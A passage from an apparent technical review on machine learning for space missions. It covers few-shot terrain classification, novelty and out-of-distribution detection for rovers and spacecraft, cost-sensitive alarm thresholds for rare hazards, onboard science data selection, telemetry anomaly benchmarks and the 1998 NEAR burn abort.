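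Encoders trained on the destination itself need fewer labels, though they still make many mistakes. In *Moonstone*, Prasad and Mazumder (2026) trained an encoder on global maps of the Moon from seven families of instruments. With the full set of labels, a simple classifier using the encoder's features identified 49 geological types with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 33.2% using features learned from ordinary photographs.

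With five examples of each type, the lunar encoder reached 23.7% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for a network without pretraining. With ten examples, the figures were 28.4% and 20.5%. Random guessing among the 49 types would be right about 2% of the time, so the encoder clearly learned something from five examples, but it was still wrong about three times out of four.

The lunar encoder also had the advantage of pretraining on maps of the whole Moon, including the test areas, though without their labels. A mission can legitimately do this on a world that orbiters have already mapped in detail. *MOMO* (2026) introduces a pretrained model for orbital images of Mars, where decades of pictures are available. Nobody could build an equivalent for the surface of Europa before the first lander arrives.

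### Whether larger models narrow the gap

Optimists expect larger models and better pretraining to close the gap. If a model is trained on billions of images and much of the scientific literature, its training data may include something similar to almost any new surface, so it might need only a few examples of that surface, or none. The vision-language model that helped plan two of Perseverance's drives could already identify sand and boulders in images of Mars.

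In a small driving experiment reported in *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained vision-language model that had not been trained on the test sites. They gave it the phrase "drivable ground" and had it score each pixel of a rover's camera image. Their software projected the scores onto a map of the ground, widened the obstacles to allow for the rover's size, and treated the scores as speeds. It then looked for the quickest route, so the rover avoided low-scoring ground unless the detour was too long.

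The rover completed all five drives around fixed obstacles in a hallway and all five in a rough field. When people or boxes moved into its path, it completed four of five drives indoors and two of five outdoors. The results are promising for a system with no local examples, but five drives per condition is a very small sample. A rover with a one-in-five chance of crashing on each drive would still complete five in a row about a third of the time.

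When the method used another pretrained model that matched images to text, the rover completed none of its drives. On real images from Mars and the Moon, the method misjudged some ground in extreme lighting.

*MarsRetrieval* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) tested the effect of model size more directly. In one task, models had to match 2,287 Mars-related pictures with their captions. Within each family of models, the versions with seven to nine billion parameters beat those with about two billion by 3.5 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. The best general model scored 54.8 when searching for pictures from captions, compared with 47.7 for MarScope, a smaller model adapted to Mars.

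It helped much less when models had to find all the examples of a named landform, such as a lava tube or a type of dune, in a set of 1,185 images. A score of 100 would mean that every correct image ranked above all the others. The best general model scored 20.9 and had about 0.4 billion parameters, fewer than several that scored lower.

MarScope is about the same size and scored 71.9, while the general model it started from scored 9.5. Many of the test images came from searches with MarScope, which might have given it an advantage, but it did equally well on ten landforms whose images scientists had collected without it. Training on Mars data helped far more here than using a larger model.

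Wang and colleagues also tested whether example pictures could replace this training, by having models search 1.4 million image tiles covering Mars. The results depended on the landform. For yardangs, ridges carved by the wind, one general model scored 2.6 out of 100 when given a description and 34.2 when given example pictures instead. For landslides, its score fell from 31.1 with a description to 6.8 with pictures. Wang and colleagues explain that Martian landforms vary so much that a small set of examples can't represent a whole class. Snowy mountains caused a similar problem in the OPS-SAT competition.

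Purohit and colleagues gave two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, definitions of the classes but no training on Martian images. Both did well at identifying sand, rock and sky in rover pictures, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.70, but their accuracy on a set of Martian landforms seen from orbit was only 34% and 36%. The models were probably familiar with sand and rock from pictures of Earth, but few ordinary photographs show the finer distinctions that geologists make on Mars.

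These scores almost certainly understate what the best current models can do. The two commercial models were small versions from May 2025, and most of the models in *MarsRetrieval* had nine billion parameters or fewer. Far more capable models have appeared since. A model that can reason about shadows, slopes and geology may do much better than one that only compares pictures.

Specialised training can improve general models as well. *LLaVA-LE* (2026) reports a 3.3-fold gain after training a vision-language model on 96,000 captioned images of the Moon. However, GPT and Gemini scored the model's answers and rated some above their own reference answers, so this is weaker evidence than a test against geologists' labels.

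A very large model may also need more resources than the spacecraft has. Ku and colleagues ran their planner on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip, and each plan took about 0.7 seconds, which is fast enough for a slow rover. The OPS-SAT satellite, however, could accept only 10 MB of parameters. A mission could keep its largest model on Earth, as the Perseverance team did, but the vehicle couldn't use it while out of contact.

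The optimists are therefore partly right about scale. Larger and more varied training sets produce features that work on other worlds, and the models' general knowledge helps them recognise common hazards without local examples. Scale is most likely to help when new terrain looks unusual but behaves like something already known, such as an oddly coloured boulder that is still an obstacle.

Scale helps less when appearance is misleading. Ku and colleagues assume that ground that looks like loose sand will probably behave like it. Rovers have had decades to test such assumptions by driving on Mars. But a model trained on all the published research on ice could still misjudge whether a smooth, bright patch on Europa will hold a rover, because the research doesn't yet contain the answer and the rover would have to press on the ice to find out.

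## Can a system tell that it is outside its experience?

A rover that misjudges a patch of ice will do less harm if its software can flag the patch as unfamiliar and stop the rover in time. An ordinary classifier gives no such warning, but any learned system that is allowed to act needs one. A system that adapts has to detect that conditions have changed, and a guardrail protects a vehicle only while the guardrail's own sensors and models are roughly right.

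### Why a classifier labels the unknown

Most classifiers produce a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a rover's network classifies terrain as sand, gravel or bedrock. For a picture of ordinary sand, its scores are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, which are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The rover then photographs a crust of frozen brine, which belongs to none of the classes. The brine matches none of them well, so the scores are −2, −6 and −7. Softmax still gives it a 98% probability of being sand, higher than for the real sand, because the formula uses only the differences between scores and the three probabilities have to add up to one.

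Engineers could add a fourth class called "other", but they could train it only on examples of things that somebody had already thought of.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right labels stay the same, as when a dog-or-cat classifier is given a photo of a dog in a raincoat. A good network may still classify it correctly. In a semantic shift, the available labels no longer fit, as when the classifier is given a photo of a fox, and any label it chooses will be wrong. A single image of an unfamiliar moon could easily involve both kinds of shift.

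### What each detector assumes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs. Most calculate a score for how unusual an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Each relies on an assumption about what makes the score rise.

The method that needs the least computation rejects any answer whose highest probability is too low. It relies on the network being less confident when it is wrong, which was not true of the brine. A variant, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. This is 4.1 for the sand and −2.0 for the brine, so a threshold of zero would separate them. The variant works only if unfamiliar pictures get low scores for every class, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

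Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the familiar examples after encoding. Earlier, a classifier based on class averages gave a picture at (30, −20) the label "loose ground" with near certainty. A distance check would have caught it, since it was more than 30 units from both averages. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the familiar examples vary in each direction:

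$$D^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average of the familiar encodings and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the first number typically varies by 1 unit and the second by 3, independently. A picture that differs from the average by 3 units in only the first number scores 9, while one that differs by 3 units in only the second scores 1.

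This method assumes that the encoder places unfamiliar things far from familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues warn that a new kind of object may have the same texture or shape as a known one. Smooth ice that can't support a rover's wheel might have almost the same encoding as smooth ice that can.

A third approach is to train several networks from different random starting parameters and flag the inputs on which they disagree. The networks should agree where they had plenty of data and differ elsewhere. But they usually learn from the same pictures, so they can make the same mistake. Running several also takes more computing. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles useful for testing but insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation.

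An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. To detect novel pictures, engineers train it only on typical ones, hoping it will rebuild novel ones badly. Stefanuk and Skonieczny (2022), in *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders*, found that too little compression can defeat this purpose, because the network then also rebuilds novel pictures in detail.

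Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other mathematicians developed, can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers set aside *n* familiar examples that the network did not train on and calculate their scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. For a new input with score *s*, they calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". The system raises an alarm if *p* is at or below a chosen level, such as 1%. With 99 examples and a 1% level, it raises an alarm only when the new score is higher than every example's score.

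The limit holds if the new input and the old examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Pictures drawn at random from one collection meet this condition, but successive pictures from a rover leaving a dune field do not. Even then, the limit applies only to how often familiar inputs cause alarms, and does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

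Engineers can also use the method to produce a set of possible labels that includes the right one at least 99% of the time. That guarantee requires pictures from the new world to be exchangeable with the old examples, so a mission can't rely on it if the distribution of pictures has shifted.

### Setting a threshold from a few pictures

With ten examples, the smallest possible value of *p* is 1/11, or about 9%, so engineers can't set a 1% limit. If they set the threshold at the highest of the ten scores, on average 9% of ordinary scenes will cause a false alarm. The true rate depends on which ten pictures they have, and there is about one chance in nine that it exceeds 20%.

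The Mahalanobis distance also requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. If an encoder produces 128 numbers, the matrix has 8,256 separate entries. With fewer than 129 examples, the standard estimate has no inverse, so engineers must simplify it, for instance by ignoring how the numbers vary together.

There are enough pictures from Earth to set a precise threshold for flagging an image as unfamiliar, but nearly everything on Europa might exceed it. A threshold based on the first few pictures taken there would suit Europa better but would be very rough.

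Examples of what should trigger the alarm also help. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of four scoring methods, two network designs and three standard image collections. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong answers under nine threats, including new classes, blur, changes in brightness and deliberate attacks.

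The thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using ordinary pictures and examples of the same threat they were then tested on. Dang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect comparable results without such examples. Adding examples of the eight other threats did not make up for the lack of them. When the coming threat is unknown, they recommend using ordinary pictures alone. Their images showed everyday objects and house numbers, not planets, but the difficulty applies at least as strongly to a mission that can't photograph in advance the unexpected things it will meet.

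### Familiar failures and strange successes

A perfect novelty detector would still miss some of a network's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating one in 54 scenarios. They knew which pictures were familiar, so they could reject all the others and count the network's mistakes on the pictures that remained. In most scenarios, more than 7% of the network's errors got past the detector, because the network had also made mistakes on familiar pictures.

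The perfect detector also rejected correct answers. One network classified about 94% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and about 80% after the researchers doubled the brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong answers. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether they scored them for catching novelty or errors. Trouble can arise in familiar conditions. For example, the Aerospace Corporation's watchdog predicted a pointing failure in orbit while its novelty score stayed low.

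This is a good argument for testing whether monitors detect errors, but a mission to a new world has no correct labels to identify errors with, so it may have to use novelty as a rough substitute.

### Unusual rocks on Mars

Novelty detection has a more modest use in planetary science, where it helps people decide which pictures to look at first. *VAD4Space* describes the standard test, which uses 477 pictures that the Curiosity rover took through six colour filters. Two experts marked the unusual geology, and researchers cut the pictures into small tiles. The detectors train on 9,302 typical tiles, then must separate 430 novel tiles from 426 typical ones.

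*VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on this test. It measured their AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random novel tile a higher score than a random typical one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best detector, PatchCore, scored 0.81, although it used only three of the six colour channels. The best of the earlier methods scored 0.705.

The researchers then made novel tiles 5% of the test, which is closer to real conditions. PatchCore's AUROC hardly changed, at 0.80, but its precision, the share of flagged tiles that really were novel, averaged about 16% across thresholds. Flagging tiles at random would give 5%. PatchCore could still help a scientist with a long queue of pictures, but if a rover stopped at every alarm, most of its stops would be for false alarms.

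PatchCore stores small patches of typical images and measures how far each new patch is from the stored ones. When Genilotti and colleagues included 5% novel tiles in the training data, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC of another detector, PaDiM, fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. On pictures of the Moon, PatchCore was barely affected. A rover that built such a store from its first pictures of a new world would run the same risk, because nobody would have checked whether those pictures were typical.

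The best detector also depends on the kind of novelty. *Comparison of novelty detection methods for multispectral images* (2020) found that some methods were better at detecting unusual shapes and others at detecting unusual colours, including infrared ones. Engineers must pick a method before they know which kind a mission will encounter. They could run several, but this would produce more false alarms.

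### Photographs of a model satellite

The best evidence that a network's confidence can reveal its errors comes from pose estimation, in which a spacecraft approaching a target works out the target's position and orientation from a picture. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a widely used test based on a satellite called Tango. Networks are trained on computer-generated pictures, then tested on 9,531 laboratory photographs of a half-scale model, 6,740 taken in soft light and 2,791 under a harsh lamp that simulates the Sun.

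Moving from synthetic to real pictures once made pose estimates much less accurate. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2023) reports that the best results on laboratory pictures in ESA's 2021 competition were about ten times worse than the best on synthetic pictures in 2019. Even the 2021 results may overstate how well the systems handled unfamiliar pictures, because some leading teams had adjusted their training using prior knowledge of the hidden test pictures, according to *FastPose-ViT* (2025).

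Newer networks have closed much of the gap. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) adapted a large pretrained encoder using only synthetic pictures of Tango. Their best system had an average rotation error of 1.17 degrees in soft light and 1.56 degrees in harsh light. Adapting the encoder itself was essential. When they froze a smaller version and trained only the layers after it, the estimated orientation was wrong by more than 30 degrees in 18% of soft-light pictures and 29% of harsh-light ones. Training a small number of added parameters inside the encoder cut both rates to under 0.5%.

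Many of the remaining large errors were mirror images of the correct pose, because Tango is nearly symmetrical. Checking whether the calculated distance was plausible would have caught only one such error in each set. Confidence was far more useful. For the smaller network in soft light, its median was 0.90 on good frames and 0.39 on those with large errors.

Church and Nikolian then discarded the least confident 2% of frames. The rate of large errors fell from 0.43% to 0.09% in soft light and from 0.47% to 0.07% in harsh light. By a rough count, they discarded about 190 frames to remove 34 large errors, which is worthwhile if another picture will arrive in a second. To remove every large error, they had to discard 10% of the frames, or 2% with a larger network.

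The network's design may help explain why confidence worked here. The network marks 11 points on the satellite, and its confidence is the average strength of those marks. Unlike softmax probabilities, the strengths don't have to add up to one, so they can all be weak when the picture is too dark to read.

However, the researchers calculated these gains when they already knew which frames were wrong, whereas a mission would have to set its threshold beforehand. The 2023 survey also warns that good results on laboratory images don't guarantee good results in space. And the researchers used confidence to detect poor views of a satellite whose shape engineers had measured, which is easier than recognising an unknown surface.

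### Which novelty matters

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines a detector's task as finding inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Whether a strange input matters therefore depends on the system's purpose and the decision it is making. An orange boulder could be the most important sight of the day for a geologist, but for choosing a rover's route it is just another boulder. Sand that looks ordinary but gives way under a wheel matters a great deal for that choice.

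Curiosity's pictures contain many novelties of little importance. Four of the eight novel classes in the standard test are marks made by the rover itself, such as drill holes and piles of dumped material. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that applies the Mahalanobis formula to the brightness of each pixel in six colours and displays the result as a heat map. The tool highlighted a dump pile that the operators already knew about and a ring around a rock. The ring was almost invisible in the ordinary colour picture, and scientists suspected that it was a thin layer of bright dust, not part of the rock. Both detections were correct, but people had to decide whether they were worth a closer look.

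For driving, engineers can monitor how the vehicle responds instead of how the scene looks. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that learn how a machine normally responds to commands and raise an alarm when the response changes, for instance because the ground has less grip. Such a detector would react to soft soil but not to the orange boulder. However, it can't warn a rover before the wheels touch the bad ground, and it doesn't help a lander, which touches down only once.

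Some researchers use language models to judge which anomalies matter. The review by Hodge and colleagues describes AESOP, which compares a robot's situation with its previous experience and uses a large language model to help choose a fallback. A related system, FORTRESS, uses such models to suggest safe places or actions, then plans a route that avoids known types of failure. In another project, engineers describe normal conditions in words, such as "a clear, bright, open road", and the system flags scenes that don't fit.

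A language model may be able to use general knowledge to work out that a shadow is harmless and that a thin sheet of ice over a crack is not, even if no rover has photographed either. The evidence is less reassuring for surfaces that nobody understands. In one experiment in the review, CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, detected closely related but unfamiliar classes with over 90% accuracy when researchers gave it the names of those classes, but nobody can supply such a list for Europa. The review also warns that small amounts of noise can sharply reduce the accuracy of large pretrained models.

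### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has a better option than following the network. A spacecraft approaching a satellite can discard a doubtful picture and wait for the next one. This works for a flash of glare, but if the target stays in shadow, later pictures may be just as bad. The spacecraft would then need another sensor, such as a laser scanner, or a safe path away from the target.

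A rover has more choices. It can photograph the ground from another angle, press on it with one wheel, take a longer route over familiar terrain, or slow down and let a guardrail apply stricter limits. It can park and refer the case to operators on Earth. If the picture might interest scientists, the rover can send it home first without changing its route. It should be cautious about adding the flagged picture to its store of normal examples, because PatchCore's collapse shows how much damage a few wrong entries can do.

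Hodge and colleagues point out that a detector can be right 99% of the time and still leave a serious hazard. Slight differences are also harder to detect than dramatic ones. A detector using a rover's cameras might easily flag a field of ice spikes but miss a slightly weaker crust.

On a first visit, too many alarms may be as serious a problem as too few. If almost every picture is unlike the training data, a sensitive detector will raise an alarm almost everywhere, which will not help the rover choose between patches of ground. The rover could then use the network only where a physical test or a separate sensor confirmed its answer. A lander in its final descent can't run such checks, so it would need the same kind of backup landing program that a guardrail requires.

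## What misclassifying a rare event costs

An alarm that stops a rover delays its work, and a missed danger can lead to the loss of the rover. How sensitive the alarm should be depends on how serious these two outcomes are and how often the danger occurs. A miss is a failure to flag an event that is present, and a false alarm is a flag for an event that is absent. Rare events are the hardest case because a network has few examples to learn from and recognising them adds little to its average accuracy, yet missing one may end the mission.

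If 1% of a rover's pictures show a hazard, a network that labels every picture safe is 99% accurate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that most standard training methods optimise for accuracy and so tend to produce this kind of network. The OPS-SAT network that recognised no farmland is a milder example. Engineers can give rare examples extra weight in training, but Ling and Sheng treat a shortage of examples as a separate problem. Giving five pictures of a crevasse more weight adds no information about what other crevasses might look like.

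Rare events on a mission can be hazards, faults or discoveries. A hazard, such as ice too weak to hold a wheel, threatens the vehicle from outside, while a fault, such as a sticking valve, starts inside it. A discovery, such as a cell-like particle in melted ice, does not threaten the vehicle, but finding one may be the reason for the mission. If a missed hazard or fault destroys the vehicle, people learn that something went wrong, but they may never learn that the system missed a discovery.

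### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a rover takes 100 pictures on each day of driving, and one picture in 10,000 shows a hazard. Its detector flags 99% of hazards (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of safe pictures (its specificity). In 100 days of driving, the rover takes 10,000 pictures, of which one, on average, shows a hazard. The detector will almost certainly flag that picture, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 safe ones. The rover therefore gets about one false alarm per day of driving, and only about one alarm in 100 is real.

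In general, for a base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

which is 0.98% here. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 0.99%. A specificity of 99.99% would raise it to about 50%, because nearly all the false alarms would disappear.

Whether the rover should stop for such an unreliable alarm depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of a hazard, *C*_F the cost of a false alarm and *C*_M the cost of a miss. Stopping costs (1 − *p*)*C*_F on average, and driving on costs *pC*_M. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

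$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and points out that the costs need not be in money. Suppose a false alarm wastes one day while people on Earth examine the picture, and a miss loses all 1,000 days the rover has left. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. After an alarm, the probability of the event is 0.98%, nearly ten times the threshold, so the rover should stop at every alarm.

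Under this policy, the rover loses about 100 days to false alarms for every 100 days of driving. The 1% chance of missing the hazard adds an average loss of another 10 days. Ignoring every alarm would lose about 1,000 days, so stopping is clearly right, but the rover spends half its time parked. If it took 1,000 pictures a day instead of 100, it would be parked for about ten days out of every eleven.

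Suppose the rover can check each alarm in 15 minutes by pressing on the ground with one wheel, and this test also has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. In 100 days of driving, the checks take about 25 hours. They clear all but one of the false alarms, so the rover loses about a day to needless stops. The chance of missing the hazard rises to about 2%, because either test could miss it, and the rover loses 20 days on average as a result. The total loss is about 22 days instead of 110.

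The saving depends on the two tests making different errors. If the same network classifies a second photograph, it may well produce the same false alarm. If half the false alarms recurred in the second photograph, the rover would still lose about 50 days to them.

The base rate is also uncertain in a new place. Engineers often train a detector on a set with far more hazards than the vehicle will meet, which makes its probabilities too high. Elkan proved how to correct them when the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′. The correction is simplest in terms of odds:

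$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose hazards made up half of the training set, and the detector gives a picture a 90% probability of showing one, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true base rate is one in 10,000, the corrected probability is 0.09%, just below the threshold, and the rover should drive on. If the base rate is one in 1,000, the corrected probability is 0.9% and the rover should stop. The formula also assumes that hazards on the new world differ from those in the training set only in how common they are. For a first visit to Europa, nobody knows the base rate or whether that assumption is true.

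### Choosing rocks for a laser

A mission can tolerate many errors if each does little harm. AEGIS is software on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers that chooses targets for their laser instruments, which measure the chemical composition of rocks. After a drive, a rover often has hours of daylight and power left before anyone on Earth has seen its new surroundings. According to JPL, which developed AEGIS, the software uses this time to take a picture, trace the outlines of rocks from edges in the image, and measure features such as their size, shape and brightness. It then rejects unsafe targets, ranks the others against a profile set by scientists, and points the instrument at the best one.

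The edge-tracing and the profile make AEGIS closer to hand-written software than to a learned system, but a learned system's mistakes in the same job would have the same consequences. In AEGIS's first year on Curiosity, more than 93% of its targets were of the material that scientists most wanted, compared with about 24% expected from aiming without a picture. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 93% covers 2.5 kilometres of ground the rover had not previously explored. Over the first four years the figure was above 86%, compared with less than 20% for aiming without a picture.

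A poor choice usually wastes one measurement. If that loss is as large as the gain from a good choice, the rover should take the measurement whenever the chance of a good target is above 50%. AEGIS easily meets this standard, but blind aiming does not. Separate safety checks guard against more serious errors, such as pointing the instrument at the Sun or hitting part of the rover. By May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance, and none of its commands on Perseverance had triggered the rover's safety protections.

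These success rates cover only the rocks that AEGIS chose, so they don't measure how many valuable rocks it passed over. A rock unlike anything in the scientists' profile could easily rank low. AEGIS has still contributed to discoveries, including the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured.

A poor choice of target could occasionally lose more than one measurement. The Perseverance team once left a site without taking a sample because measurements on AEGIS's targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry they wanted. If those targets had been unrepresentative, the team might have driven away from the sample it was looking for.

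### Discoveries that never reach Earth

Software that decides which data to send to Earth can make errors that nobody notices. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, describes ESA's Φ-Sat-1 satellite, which used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures of Earth. If the network wrongly discarded a clear picture of a field, a satellite could photograph the field again, but a lander on Europa may have only one chance to examine a particular sample of ice.

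*Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* estimates that a set of life-detection instruments could produce 10,000 times more raw data than the spacecraft could send from Europa or Enceladus. Suppose a microscope takes a million pictures, ten of them show something remarkable, and the spacecraft can send only 100. A detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 10,000 ordinary pictures along with the ten. If the software picked 100 of the flagged pictures at random to send, the chance that any remarkable picture reached Earth would be only about one in ten.

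The software therefore has to rank the pictures as well as flag them, and its ranking depends on what engineers expect to find. *Science Autonomy for Ocean Worlds Astrobiology* (2024) notes that new, uncharacterised features may be the most interesting ones in a search that makes few assumptions about what life is like. A network trained on microbes from Earth might rank these features near the bottom.

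A mission could reserve ten of the 100 places for random pictures, to check what the software was discarding. But the chance that any of the ten showed something remarkable would be about one in 10,000. Storing the discarded pictures would help more, if the lander survived long enough for scientists to ask for them.

### False signs of life

The rule for stopping a rover also applies to a possible sign of life, but the consequences of an error depend on who is deciding. On the spacecraft, a false positive takes up space that another picture could have used, while a miss may lose the discovery, so the software should flag doubtful cases. On Earth, mistakenly announcing life could mislead other scientists for years and shape later missions, so an announcement needs much stronger evidence than a flag does.

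One positive result is rarely enough if life is unlikely to begin with. Suppose the chance that a sample contains life is one in 1,000, and a test has 99% sensitivity and specificity. A positive result raises the probability to only 9%. A second positive result, from an independent test, raises it to 91%, and a third to 99.9%. If the starting chance is one in a million, three positive results raise it to only about 49%. Scientists do not know the right starting figure for Europa, and they can reasonably disagree about it by more than a factor of 1,000.

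This is a good reason to combine several kinds of evidence, such as chemical composition, movement and visible structure. JPL built a prototype instrument suite for this, the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor. JPL's *Onboard Science Autonomy* gives the aim as summarising and prioritising data from several instruments so that scientists receive overlapping lines of evidence. But the calculation above works only if the tests make different mistakes. A lifeless mineral grain that drifts in a current and has the outline of a cell could pass tests of both shape and movement.

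Choosing the most life-like pictures can also mislead scientists. If one lifeless particle in 100,000 looks like a cell, a million pictures of single lifeless particles will include about ten that do, and the software will send them all. Scientists who saw only those ten would take them as far stronger evidence of life than they are. The spacecraft therefore also needs to report how many particles it examined and what the typical ones looked like.

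### Faults in the spacecraft itself

Spacecraft constantly measure their own temperatures, voltages and other conditions, and send the readings to Earth as telemetry. Simple alarms go off when a reading leaves its normal range, but operators usually find subtler faults by hand. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) provides labelled, anonymised telemetry from ESA missions to test whether software could do better. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies in 14 years, and Mission 2 has 31 in three and a half years.

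Mission 2 also has 613 rare nominal events, which are unusual but harmless changes that operators planned or expected, such as manoeuvres and calibrations. A detector can't always distinguish these from anomalies from the readings alone. For example, a reset is normal if operators commanded it and an anomaly if they didn't.

Most of the standard methods in the benchmark raised far too many alarms. A pruned version of Telemanom, which predicts each reading with a neural network and flags large errors, had the best precision on Mission 1. On a subset of six channels, 99.9% of its alarms were real, but it found only 42% of the events. On the full set of channels, it found 87% of the events, but only 5% of its alarms were real. Each extra channel is another opportunity for a false alarm. On Mission 2, no method accurately distinguished the nine real anomalies in the test data from the many planned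 events.

*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can miss most events despite high accuracy. On the small set of Mission 1 channels, one of the paper's networks was 89.8% accurate but found only 1.15% of the events. The accuracy figure must include ordinary moments, because under the paper's formula for events, accuracy could not exceed the share of events found. The same type of network did much better on the full set of Mission 1 channels but poorly on the Mission 2 channels.

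*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no labelled faults. Each month, the method learns what is normal from the previous month's readings and adjusts its alarm threshold. The table shows results on the full sets of channels. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies divided the data differently and did not all calculate precision the same way.

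| Study | Detector | Mission 1: alarms that were real | Mission 1: events found | Mission 2: alarms that were real | Mission 2: events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues | Isolation forest | Under 0.1% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 90.3% |
| Kotowski and colleagues | Telemanom, pruned | 5.0% | 87.0% | 5.8% | 96.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Graph attention network | 83.2% | 62.7% | 14.6% | 62.1% |
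| Nguyen and colleagues | Multiscale convolutional network | 61.7% | 53.1% | 24.3% | 68.7% |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Retrained monthly | 85.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% | 62.1% |

The monthly method is an advance in limiting false alarms, but it still missed more than half of the events on Mission 1. On Mission 2 it flagged about a fifth of ordinary readings, which it merged into a smaller number of alarms. The researchers used different models for the two missions after analysing each mission's full data, which a new mission would not have. The method raises its first alarms in the second month, too late for a lander that lasts 20 days. Telemetry from the cruise could supply earlier training data, but landing changes a spacecraft's temperatures and workload, so much of what the detector had learned as normal might no longer apply.

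These studies all report a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision (*P*), the share of alarms that were real, than to recall (*R*), the share of events found:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that false alarms can trigger unnecessary interventions that use up limited resources. The monthly method scored 0.70 on Mission 1. If its precision and recall were swapped, so that it found 85% of events but only 41% of its alarms were real, it would score 0.46. The swapped version might still be the better detector for a spacecraft that is out of contact and could be lost to a single undetected fault.

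### A false alarm during an engine burn

In December 1998 a false alarm stopped NASA's NEAR spacecraft from entering orbit around the asteroid Eros as planned. Its hand-written software would abort an engine burn if the sideways acceleration passed 0.10 metres per second squared, a sign of uncontrolled thrust. When the main engine started, the normal jolt probably exceeded 0.15, and the software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999) conclude in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* that the threshold was too low and the software should have ignored the readings during start-up or allowed a higher limit.

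The engine had fired only once before in space, in July 1997. That normal start produced a similar jolt, but nobody recognised its significance, and engineers did not use the example when they set the limit.

The sequence that should have made NEAR safe after the false alarm was missing a command, and the spacecraft began to turn abnormally. Controllers lost contact with it for 27 hours, and it used 29 kilograms of fuel. A new burn two weeks later put it on course to reach Eros 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but little or no margin.

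A similar interruption at a less critical time did far less harm. In early 2000, incorrect data in the attitude control system put NEAR into a safe hold while it was preparing for another burn. SpaceRef's *NEAR Science Update* reports that the spacecraft resumed normal operations on 2 February and carried out a revised burn the next day.

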